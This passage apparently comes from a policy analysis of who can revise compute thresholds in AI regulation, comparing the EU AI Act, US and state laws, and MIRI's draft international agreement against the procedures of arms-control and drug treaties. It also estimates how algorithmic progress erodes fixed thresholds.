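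A third group objects to the criterion itself. Digital Magazin argues that an efficiently designed model below the threshold can have more dangerous abilities than a wasteful one just above it. Annex XIII partly answers this, since it lets the Commission designate such a model. But someone has to notice the model first, and its compute doesn't oblige the provider to report it. Recital 111 also calls for benchmarks and indicators of ability to supplement the threshold. The July 2026 regulation should help, because officials who can test models directly will learn how well compute predicts a model's abilities.

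The Commission's most promising option under its existing power is probably to add a second, higher threshold. Providers of models between 10²⁵ and the higher number would still notify the Commission, but would have an easier way to show that their models do not pose systemic risk. Providers above the higher number would have to meet the full duties at once. A delegated act might not be able to simplify the procedure this way, because the Commission can amend the thresholds in Article 51 but not the steps in Article 52. Raising the threshold would also make the Annex XIII criteria more important, because they would be the only way to reach models the threshold no longer covered. In the February note, however, work on the criteria for systemic risk ranked behind other tasks.

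### Who may change the number in the United States

American rules have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. These figures were provisional, and the order required the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly.

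Commerce began to use that power in September 2024, when it proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models. For clusters of chips, which the order also covered, the proposal raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. Commerce never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended both the threshold and the power to revise it. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, its thresholds are easy to set and to abolish.

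A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in the statute itself. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has the number in its text, so changing it would normally require a new law.

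| Rule | Threshold | Who may change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Under review since 2025, unchanged |
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Unchanged, first advice due by January 2027 |
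| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Legislature | Not yet in force |

A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP currently has the full set of duties in Europe and none under these state laws. Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ would remove that difference, so companies operating in both the EU and the US have a reason to prefer that figure to any other. But California's yearly recommendations could soon lead its legislature to adopt a new threshold, and the Commission and the states have no obligation to change their thresholds together.

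## Draft AI agreements and the power to move their thresholds

The EU uses its compute threshold to decide which companies must test their models and report on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above its compute threshold. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published this draft in November 2025. They fear that developers will build a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. They want governments to halt progress towards one, possibly for decades.

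No government has adopted the draft or any of the similar treaties others have proposed. But MIRI's draft includes the full text of its clauses, so readers can work out who could move a threshold, how fast, and what a state that disagrees could do.

### What the thresholds decide

Article II of the draft sets three thresholds:

| Threshold | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train a model with more |
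| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may use more to train an existing model further |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Developers need approval and accept monitoring above it |

The ban on training starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold. In August 2025, that was slightly less compute than had been used to train models near the leading edge, such as V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* attributes the low numbers to uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous model needs.

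The separate limit on post-training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they can stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

The draft also specifies how developers count operations. They take either the number of operations in the format they used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to bit length, as in the American chip rules, 10²⁴ operations on 32-bit numbers count as 2 × 10²⁴. The same number of operations on 8-bit numbers still counts as 10²⁴, so a developer cannot lower the count by using numbers shorter than 16 bits. This avoids the gap that the 2006 computer formula left for shorter numbers.

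Moving a threshold would also change when governments may use force. Under Article II, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Article XII lets any party respond to credible evidence of such an attempt, first with measures like sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. States outside the agreement can also be targeted. If the strict threshold fell from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, a government that allowed a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could be accused of attempting to build superintelligence, even though the same run would have been legal before the change. Changes to the chemical schedules or the Wassenaar lists have no comparable effect.

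### Who may change them

The draft creates an Executive Council as its deciding body. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and tests models. Its head, the Director-General, serves a four-year term and can serve a second. The Council appoints the Director-General and can recall them, in both cases by consensus, so the United States and China must both agree.

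Article IV allows the technical body to modify the thresholds through the process in Article III. But Article III only allows it to propose changes, through the Director-General, and gives each Council member a veto over its decisions. The two articles don't make clear whether a proposed change takes effect if neither member responds. It would if changes stand unless vetoed, but not if the Council has to approve them.

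Article XIV suggests that changes take effect unless vetoed, since it lets the technical body change definitions "subject to the Executive Council's veto power". In MIRI's *Summary*, a short account from May 2026, the technical body also updates the thresholds and Council members can veto its decisions. If so, the draft needs a deadline for vetoes, and it has none. A member could let a lower threshold take effect and veto it a year later, after developers had changed their plans. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 90 days to object.

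The draft also doesn't name anyone to decide whether a change is technical. Article XIV requires a formal amendment for "fundamental revisions" to the purpose of an article. Cutting the strict threshold to 10²⁰ FLOP would ban training that a single Nvidia H100 chip, the draft's unit of computing capacity, could finish in about 28 hours. A state could reasonably call that change fundamental. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, the conference of all parties would settle such a dispute, but the draft has no such conference.

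If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately and alone change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. By contrast, the OPCW's Director-General has sixty days to evaluate a proposal and has no power to adopt one.

Article VIII has a drafting problem. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the technical body is supposed to adjust these restrictions through the process in Article III. But Article VIII is not on the list of articles covered by the ordinary power in Article III, though the emergency power does cover it. As written, the clearest way to adjust the restrictions is therefore to declare an emergency and then get the Council's approval.

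### Permits, permitted techniques and exemptions

Developers need permission for each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Their government reports the run in advance and gives the technical body access to the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. The technical body can monitor the run. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause that run or a whole class of runs for as long as it considers necessary, with no thirty-day limit.

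Developers in this range may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. A new training method stays off limits in monitored runs until the technical body adds it, so an outdated whitelist blocks harmless methods. A drug schedule works the opposite way, leaving dangerous new substances uncontrolled until they are added.

The emergency clause does not mention the whitelist, so it is unclear whether the Director-General could use the thirty-day power to remove a permitted method that the technical body found to be dangerous. The technical body could still pause every run that used the method.

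The technical body can also loosen the rules by exempting safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe, even when a run exceeds the strict threshold. Exemptions don't need a Council vote, but a Council member can veto them. The categories would be hard to apply to general-purpose models. A company could present a model trained on medical questions as medical technology, although it might also have learned a great deal else.

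### A sudden efficiency gain

The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for the same ability about sevenfold. Suppose a laboratory discovers another method that cuts it to a fifth. A model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the strict threshold, would then take 6 × 10²³ and fall below it. To keep the ban as strict as before, the Director-General would have to lower the threshold to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and could do so the same day.

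The cut would achieve less than it seems to, because developers who obey the rules cannot use the new method above the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP until the technical body whitelists it. Below that level, a run with the new method is equivalent to at most 5 × 10²² FLOP with the old ones, a twentieth of the strict threshold. The strict threshold is a hundred times the monitored one, so an unmonitored run could match a run at the strict threshold only if its method were a hundred times as efficient. The whitelist therefore gives the Council time to consider a permanent change, if the inspectors can recognise an unlisted method in a developer's code.

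Developers who break the rules would ignore the lower threshold too, but a stricter limit on unmonitored chips would hinder them more. Under Article V, owners may keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total capacity, outside the monitored facilities. The paper estimates that a cluster of this size would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With the new method, the cluster would need only 2 × 10²³ FLOP for the same result, which would take less than five months. To restore the two years, the Director-General would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about three.

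Such a limit might be impossible to enforce. The authors think clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy for governments to find, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They suggest the limit might one day have to fall to eight chips. A thirty-day order would also leave owners little time to comply. The draft gives them 120 days from its entry into force to register their clusters and move them to monitored facilities, but it sets no period for clusters that a later change brings under the rules.

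### One Council member refuses to extend a cut

Suppose the Director-General cuts the strict threshold from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP on 1 March. If the United States wants to make the cut permanent and China does not, the cut expires on 31 March and the threshold returns to 10²⁴. China doesn't have to give a reason, and no other state can call for a vote.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) expects this kind of disagreement. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany. It describes a plausible starting point in which one government is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. Two such governments could agree on a first set of limits and still disagree about every later cut.

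The United States could keep most of the effect of the cut anyway. Every run between 2 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP in any member state, including China, still needs an American inspector's written approval, and Washington could tell its inspectors to refuse. Either country can therefore lower the limit for everyone on its own, down to the monitored threshold, but both must agree before anyone can train a model above that threshold. If China responded by refusing approvals too, nobody could legally train a model above 10²² FLOP.

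The inspectors' power does not cover unmonitored chips or runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no permission. If the emergency change had lowered the size limit for unmonitored clusters, China's refusal would fully restore the old limit. The draft also names the United States and China as the countries that can refuse a run. If the Council admitted India, for example, India could veto a change to a threshold but not an individual run.

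### An emergency renewed every thirty days

If the Director-General instead ordered the same cut again each time it expired, twelve orders in a row would keep the lower threshold in force for 360 days without the Council's approval.

The draft does not expressly forbid repeating an order. The objecting state would argue that a repeated order is an extension, which needs the Council's approval. That is the better reading, because otherwise the time limit would have no purpose. But it would be harder to apply if the Director-General cut the threshold to 2 × 10²³ in March and 1.9 × 10²³ in April, citing new test results each time.

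The objecting state would have few ways to stop this. It has a veto over the technical body's decisions, but the draft does not settle whether the veto can end an emergency change during its first thirty days. If it can, an emergency change lasts only as long as both members accept it. If it cannot, the state has to rely on the Council, which needs consensus to recall the Director-General or to rule on a complaint about how the agreement is working, so the state that likes the cuts can block both.

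A member could also leave, but Article XV requires twelve months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its monitored chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would make leaving much harder than it is under the Montreal Protocol.

A short addition to the emergency clause would solve most of this. It could bar the Director-General from repeating a change, or making a similar one on the same grounds, for six months unless the Council approves. It could also state whether a single member may end an emergency change early.

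### Can an emergency change raise a threshold?

The emergency clause covers "time-sensitive changes" and does not specify whether thresholds may be raised or only lowered. The Director-General could therefore raise a threshold after deciding that inaction posed a security risk, for instance because a state under cyberattack wanted to train a defensive model. The authors probably did not intend this. They describe their agreement as resilient to short-term pressure to relax thresholds because relaxing them requires consensus in the Council.

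Raising a threshold for thirty days is much more dangerous than lowering it, which delays developers by a month. If the strict threshold rose to 10²⁵ FLOP for thirty days, fewer than 4,000 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed could complete a training run of that size, and the model would still exist after the threshold returned to 10²⁴. The American and Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve the run, unless the Director-General had also raised the monitored threshold, which the clause allows.

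Negotiators could allow the emergency power to be used only to make thresholds stricter, reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, or widen research bans. A state that urgently needed a larger model could still ask for an exemption, although the technical body can also grant exemptions without a vote.

### The version published with the book

MIRI based its draft on *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The earlier text has the same thresholds and thirty-day emergency power, but its institutions resemble those of the OPCW. All member states sit in a Conference, and it has a Technical Secretariat instead of the Coalition Technical Body.

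| | Book version | MIRI draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected | United States and China, with others possible |
| Changing a threshold | Majority, after 24 hours of seeking consensus | Technical body, subject to a veto by any Council member |
| After a thirty-day emergency change | Majority | Consensus |
| Exemptions | Two thirds of the Council | Technical body, subject to the same veto |
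| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency takes more time | Written approval of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Recalling the Director-General | Two thirds of the Council | Consensus |
| Formal amendment | All parties | Council only, by consensus |

The book version would make it easier to resolve an objection to keeping an emergency cut. If one Council member objected, the others would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote. A Council majority could also end a Director-General's repeated emergency orders, and ten of the 15 members could remove the Director-General. The emergency clause still has no rule against repeating a change or raising a threshold.

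The voting rules would have worried the largest AI powers, however. A majority of those present and voting can change a threshold, and ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Even with all 15 present, the ten elected members could outvote the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France together. The Council could raise a threshold for everyone by the same majority, but it would need two thirds of its members to exempt a single project.

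The formal amendment procedure in Article XIV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft is confusing. A proposal needs the support of a third of the parties before the others formally consider it, and all parties must accept it. But if the Council recommends a proposal, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This rule appears to come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it applies only to technical changes. Here it seems to apply to amendments of the treaty itself, so a government could accept new obligations by missing a deadline. The draft also has no next step for a proposal that one party rejects, whereas under the Convention a rejected change to the chemical schedules goes to the Conference.

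The November draft gives other states much less influence. Under its Article XIV, the Council circulates an amendment to all parties with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once the Council members agree. The other parties don't vote on or ratify it. They may recommend amendments, which the Council does not have to adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. They also each send a representative to the division that sets the boundaries of banned research. Still, the United States and China could together rewrite the agreement for every member, whereas the permanent members of the Security Council cannot amend the UN Charter on their own.

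The authors replaced the strong international agency with a body that mainly helps governments coordinate, leaving much of the verification to the United States and China. They argue that decision-making should reflect where AI is developed, and that an agreement is most flexible when few parties must approve a change. They also wanted the two countries to check each other's compliance while giving up as little autonomy as possible.

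The argument from power is stronger than the argument from flexibility. Both governments would probably ignore a majority vote that cut American or Chinese training limits against their wishes. The argument from flexibility holds only while the two agree, when they can settle a change in one conversation and a 15-member Council would take longer to consult. Under the book version's majority rule, a disagreement between two members does not stop the process.

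### Other treaty proposals

Andrea Miotti's proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, combines a limit on compute with a broad definition of dangerous AI systems. The definition covers human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all mental tasks), superintelligence, and any system that poses severe global or national security risks. The last category can cover systems that nobody has built yet, just as the general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention can cover new chemicals. But governments would often disagree about which systems the category includes.

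Miotti's proposal defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now train mostly on numbers with fewer bits, so the treaty would need a rule for converting those operations into 32-bit equivalents. Without one, a company could argue that few of its operations counted towards the cap. If the cap were in the treaty's main text, changing it would require a formal amendment unless the parties had agreed on a shorter procedure.

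Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals, then proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit to audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

The decision to pause would rest on the institutes' judgement, so governments would not have to revise a number each time models improved. The compute threshold would still determine which models the institutes examined. Moving the threshold would affect developers less than under the MIRI draft, because crossing it would lead to an audit instead of a ban. States might therefore be more willing to let the institutes move it, at least downwards.

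### Objections to the MIRI draft

Some critics who share MIRI's fear of superintelligence think the draft would halt too much. They argue that a ban on AI research would also slow safety work, which may require more capable models. They would let developers continue under strict controls as long as they could show that each step was safe. The authors reply that early, more capable systems might be neither safe nor controllable, so relying on them would be a gamble.

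This dispute also concerns the power to raise thresholds. The authors suggest conditions for ending the halt, including years of success in solving safety problems and broad agreement that the methods work. They leave the details open, and the articles on revision include none of these conditions. The Council could lift the ban before the conditions are met, or one member could block lifting it after the others considered them met.

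Other critics doubt that any compute threshold could keep up with better methods. If superintelligence eventually became possible with 10²⁰ FLOP, governments would have to monitor individual chips. The authors accept that ordinary computers could become dangerous if progress continued, and they call monitoring people's own computers morally undesirable. They included the research ban to prevent this, so the thresholds depend on it. But the ban is harder to verify, because a few people with very little equipment can start developing a new method.

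Another objection is that the agreement would give governments new powers to monitor researchers and control computing. The authors concede the risk of authoritarian abuse but think uncontrolled development is riskier, since a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They propose three safeguards: narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. With only two Council members, the last of these would amount to each government restraining the other.

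The conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in July 2026, still acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, so it describes a gradual route to one. Early on, the United States and China would notify each other of training runs above agreed thresholds, without banning any. A mistake in those thresholds would do little harm, so the two governments could practise revising them before thresholds determined which models they had to prohibit.

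## What the cases have in common, and what an AI agreement could take from them

The table puts the five questions to each procedure. Times run from proposal to entry into force unless an entry gives other limits.

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides | What a dissenting state can do | Time taken | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules | Any member state | All members by silence, or two thirds of those voting if one objects | Force a vote, but not opt out | 600 days | Once, in 2019 |
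| Wassenaar lists | Any member state | 42 members by consensus | Block the change | Yearly cycle, up to three years for a new technology | Nearly every year |
| Nuclear suppliers' lists | Any member state | 48 members by consensus | Block the change | Usually settled at a yearly meeting | 25 revisions of lists and guidelines by 2023 |
| IAEA reporting annexes | No fixed proposer; government experts advise | Board of Governors by majority | Argue and vote, but not opt out | Four months from the Board's decision | Never |
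| US computer and chip limits | Commerce Department, often after industry requests | The executive | Other governments keep their own limits | 405 days between the first chip rule and its revision | Often since the 1990s |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Any party, after expert reports | Parties by consensus, or by a double majority | Leave on a year's notice | About 14 months | At seven meetings |
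| UN drug schedules | World Health Organization (WHO) | 53-member commission by majority | Appeal; partial opt-out under the 1971 treaty | Five months from expert meeting to vote in 2026 | Most years |
| EU dual-use list | Member states report commitments | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Withhold its commitment | 176 and 219 days | 2025 and 2026 |
| EU AI Act threshold | Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Seek allies in the Council, or sue | About six months from adoption | Not by late November 2026 |
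| MIRI's draft AI agreement | Technical body | United States and China, each with a veto | Other members can leave on 12 months' notice | Same day in an emergency | Draft only |

In most of these procedures, experts assess a change and governments decide on it. The US Commerce Department and the European Commission do both, but each works under a legislature that can take the power away and courts that can review its decisions. Rival governments in an AI agreement would have no shared legislature or courts, so letting a technical body make the final decision would be a much bigger step for them.

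The right to propose a change also matters. After the Salisbury poisoning, seven months passed before any government proposed a change to the chemical schedules, and the OPCW's staff could not propose one themselves. In 2026, governments that wanted looser rules for the coca leaf could not vote for them because WHO had proposed no change. An AI agreement could avoid both problems by letting the technical body and every member propose changes.

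States often leave a delegated power unused until something goes wrong. The chemical schedules stayed the same for 23 years and changed only after a poisoning. The nuclear suppliers wrote their dual-use list after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme, and the IAEA's Board has never used its power over the reporting annexes. But the Wassenaar members, the nuclear suppliers and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs revise their lists regularly without any shock, because they have scheduled meetings and experts who prepare for them. An AI agreement could require a yearly vote on whether to keep or change each threshold, though this would also give members who want looser limits a yearly chance to bargain for them.

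Governments delegate changes to a numerical limit more readily when the treaty already lists what is being limited. The Montreal parties can tighten the limit on a listed gas for everyone at once, but adding HFCs took an amendment that 24 parties had still not ratified almost ten years later. There are exceptions. The drug commission adds new substances by vote, and the Kyoto parties kept their emissions targets out of the easier procedure even though the targets were only numbers.

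Negotiators of an AI agreement should therefore name every quantity they may one day want to limit. Barnett lists developments that could get around a limit on training compute, including training spread over many small clusters and models that gain ability by running longer. The agreement could include a ceiling on the compute used to run a model, set so high at first that nobody reaches it. The parties could then lower it without ratification. Some governments would probably refuse to accept a limit that has no present use.

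A broad prohibition makes an outdated list less harmful, since an unlisted nerve agent is still an illegal weapon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly bans developing superintelligence by any means. But it defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can test for that safely. Barnett's wider category of "catastrophically dangerous" models also includes models that could substantially help to build a dangerous one, and models that someone could modify for either purpose. A ban on that category would catch more models, but governments would argue over whether it covered almost every leading one.

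Updating a definition late can also do more lasting damage in AI than in chemistry. When the new nerve agents went on the schedule, laboratories that held them had to declare them. A model trained legally under an outdated threshold would still exist after the change, and according to Barnett, verifying that its owner has deleted every copy is an unsolved problem. Training produces many copies, the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a model that needed 10,000 chips to train can run on a few.

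### How fast methods improve

How much harm a delay does depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from more than 200 test results that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, which later writers usually round to 3.

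*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of a factor of 6 a year for algorithmic progress. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to show how much ability rises with training compute alone, then credits the rest of the improvement among leading models to algorithms. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

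Other figures partly repeat these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes its range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study, and Barnett's range of 3 to 60 draws partly on Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a factor of about 2.5. Its main input measures the compute needed to run a model, so the result is less relevant to training thresholds than the other figures. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

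| Source | Central estimate per year | Range per year | Growth over 600 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 | 5.5 (2.7–15) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1–50 | 19 (1–620) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | none | 2–6 | 3–19 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | 4.5 (2–28) |
| Barnett | none | 3–60 | 6–840 |

### What a delay costs

Suppose a threshold stays at T while methods improve by a factor of g a year. After d days, a developer who trains right up to the threshold gets a model that would have needed this much compute on the first day:

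T × g^(d/365)

For a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a delay of 600 days and progress of 3x a year, the result is 10²⁴ × 3^1.64, or about 6 × 10²⁴. With progress of 6x a year, the result is 1.9 × 10²⁵, nearly twice the EU's threshold.

| Delay | Days | At 3x a year | At 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules, proposal to entry into force | 600 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Chemical schedules, poisoning to entry into force | 826 | 12 | 58 |
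| Yearly plenary, longest wait | 365 | 3 | 6 |
| Yearly plenary, plus the EU's 351 days to apply the 2025 changes | 716 | 8.6 | 34 |
| Montreal adjustment | 426 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| EU delegated act, from adoption | 182 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Emergency order after 30 days | 30 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The last two columns give the multiple of the original threshold. They assume that progress is steady, that it is as fast at 10²⁴ FLOP as in the data behind the estimates, and that developers are allowed to use every new method. The emergency row assumes that officials need 30 days to notice an improvement and act. The Director-General in MIRI's proposal could issue the order the same day, but only after someone had recognised the need for it.

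*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also allows a rough translation into ability, on a scale where GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With training compute held fixed, better methods add about 0.3 points a year (the range is 0.1 to 0.5), or about 0.5 points in 600 days. A threshold left unchanged for that long would therefore allow an improvement nearly as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

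These figures may well be too high for an agreement that caps compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations since 2012. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than half. Two of them, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, made up 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale), and both help more as compute grows. The transformer needed about an eighth of the older design's compute to reach an easy performance target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

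At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5x a year. If progress under a cap were that slow, efficiency would about double during a 600-day delay.

That is probably too optimistic for a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than anything a developer would train near the cap. They also covered only the main training run, which leaves out the newer "reasoning" models that developers improve mostly by further training after that run. The objection is stronger against extrapolating the fastest estimates, and a research ban like MIRI's would slow progress further. It is weaker for the EU, where developers can keep increasing their compute.

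Negotiators can allow for a slow procedure by setting the threshold well below the level they fear, and MIRI chose 10²⁴ partly for this reason. If negotiators thought models became dangerous at 10²⁵, a limit of 10²⁴ would leave a tenfold margin. Progress of 3x a year would use up that margin in 765 days, and progress of 6x a year would use it up in 469 days. The margin would therefore outlast the chemical timetable only at the slower rate.

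A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models, like the EU's, has to rise instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about 5x a year, or 14-fold over 600 days. The same delay could therefore leave one threshold 19 times too high and another 14 times too low. The parties have to agree on what the threshold is for before anyone can judge a proposed revision.

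An emergency power is useful against a sudden gain like the transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 8 to 29 in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. A published schedule can handle steady progress, because waiting 90 days instead of 30 would raise the multiple only from 1.1 to 1.3 at the slower rate and from 1.2 to 1.6 at the faster.

### Replacing tests as well as numbers

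An agreement with a capability threshold would have to update its test as well as its number. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, published by the technology outlet QbitAI (September 2026), reports that the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems at the launch in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer separate the strongest models. This took about 14 months, less time than the OPCW's members needed to change their schedules.

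Longer tasks postpone the problem but take longer to prepare. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software and research tasks and then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Tadepalli's paper uses METR's finding that the length of task models can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it would grow 24-fold in 600 days, from 16 hours to about 380, or nearly ten working weeks. METR would have to pay skilled people to spend that long on such a task, and models would keep improving while they worked.

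An annex that sets a capability threshold would have to specify the testing software as well as the test questions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for the same model on the same set of puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9 per cent with software that used features OpenAI had designed. A threshold of 80 per cent would have covered the model in the second set-up but not in the first.

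A common scale would let experts replace a test without reopening the number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places 179 models and 38 tests on one scale with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ability at the frontier has risen by about 0.55 a year, so on a test with α = 3, the leading model's score would rise from 50 per cent to 84 per cent in one year and to 96 per cent in two.

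Suppose an agreement set its threshold at an ability of 3.0. When the first test stopped being useful, the technical body would run a group of models on both the old test and a new one, use the results to place the new test on the same scale, and drop the old one. The threshold would stay at 3.0. American officials did something similar in 2006, when they converted their old computer limits into a new unit.

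The method is weakest for the newest and hardest tests, which are the ones an agreement would need. Few models do well on them, so the formula tends to overestimate their difficulty. The first models to succeed on a new test would then look more capable than they were, so the rule would apply to them too early. A single scale also hides differences between abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. Limits on cyberattacks and biological weapons would need separate scales, with fewer tests for each. Experts can also shift the results by choosing which tests to include. For example, splitting one test into two similar ones doubles its weight.

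Developers have the best information for writing tests. They know how to get the most out of their own models, and some say outsiders underestimate what the models can do. They also find faults that others miss. When OpenAI audited a widely used coding test in February 2026, it found that at least 59 per cent of the 138 problems it checked had faulty grading that rejected correct answers (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). But a developer loses money if a test shows that its product is dangerous. The same audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which is a reason to keep tests secret from the companies they cover.

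One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would divide testing by risk. Accredited private auditors would run routine tests, using the model as any customer would. Public testers with security clearance would test for the gravest risks, which may require access to the model's inner workings. This would be harder in an international agreement, because a government may let only its own testers look inside its companies' models, and other governments would then have to trust the results. The United States and China probably would not trust each other's results, so they would need joint testing teams.

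When existing tests can no longer show whether a model is dangerous, what happens to it depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator has to show that it is dangerous, the model goes unrestricted, but if the developer has to show that it is safe, the model stays restricted until someone writes a better test. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil favour putting the burden on developers, although they accept that developers cannot yet provide full proof. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince a government, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Such a trial would be slower than a written test but much harder to dismiss.

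### Who could hold the power

A council of leading AI states has the strongest practical case. Its members would host the companies and most of the chips, so they could carry out their decisions. But a single hostile member can block every change, as Russia has done with new technologies in the Wassenaar Arrangement. States outside the council would also have no vote on the threshold, which may discourage them from joining the agreement.

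A conference of all parties would give every member a say. Under Miotti's compute cap treaty, for example, members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. In the chemical and ozone treaties, a conference can also overrule a lone objector. But most members of an AI agreement would have no large AI developers, so they would be voting on rules for other countries' industries.

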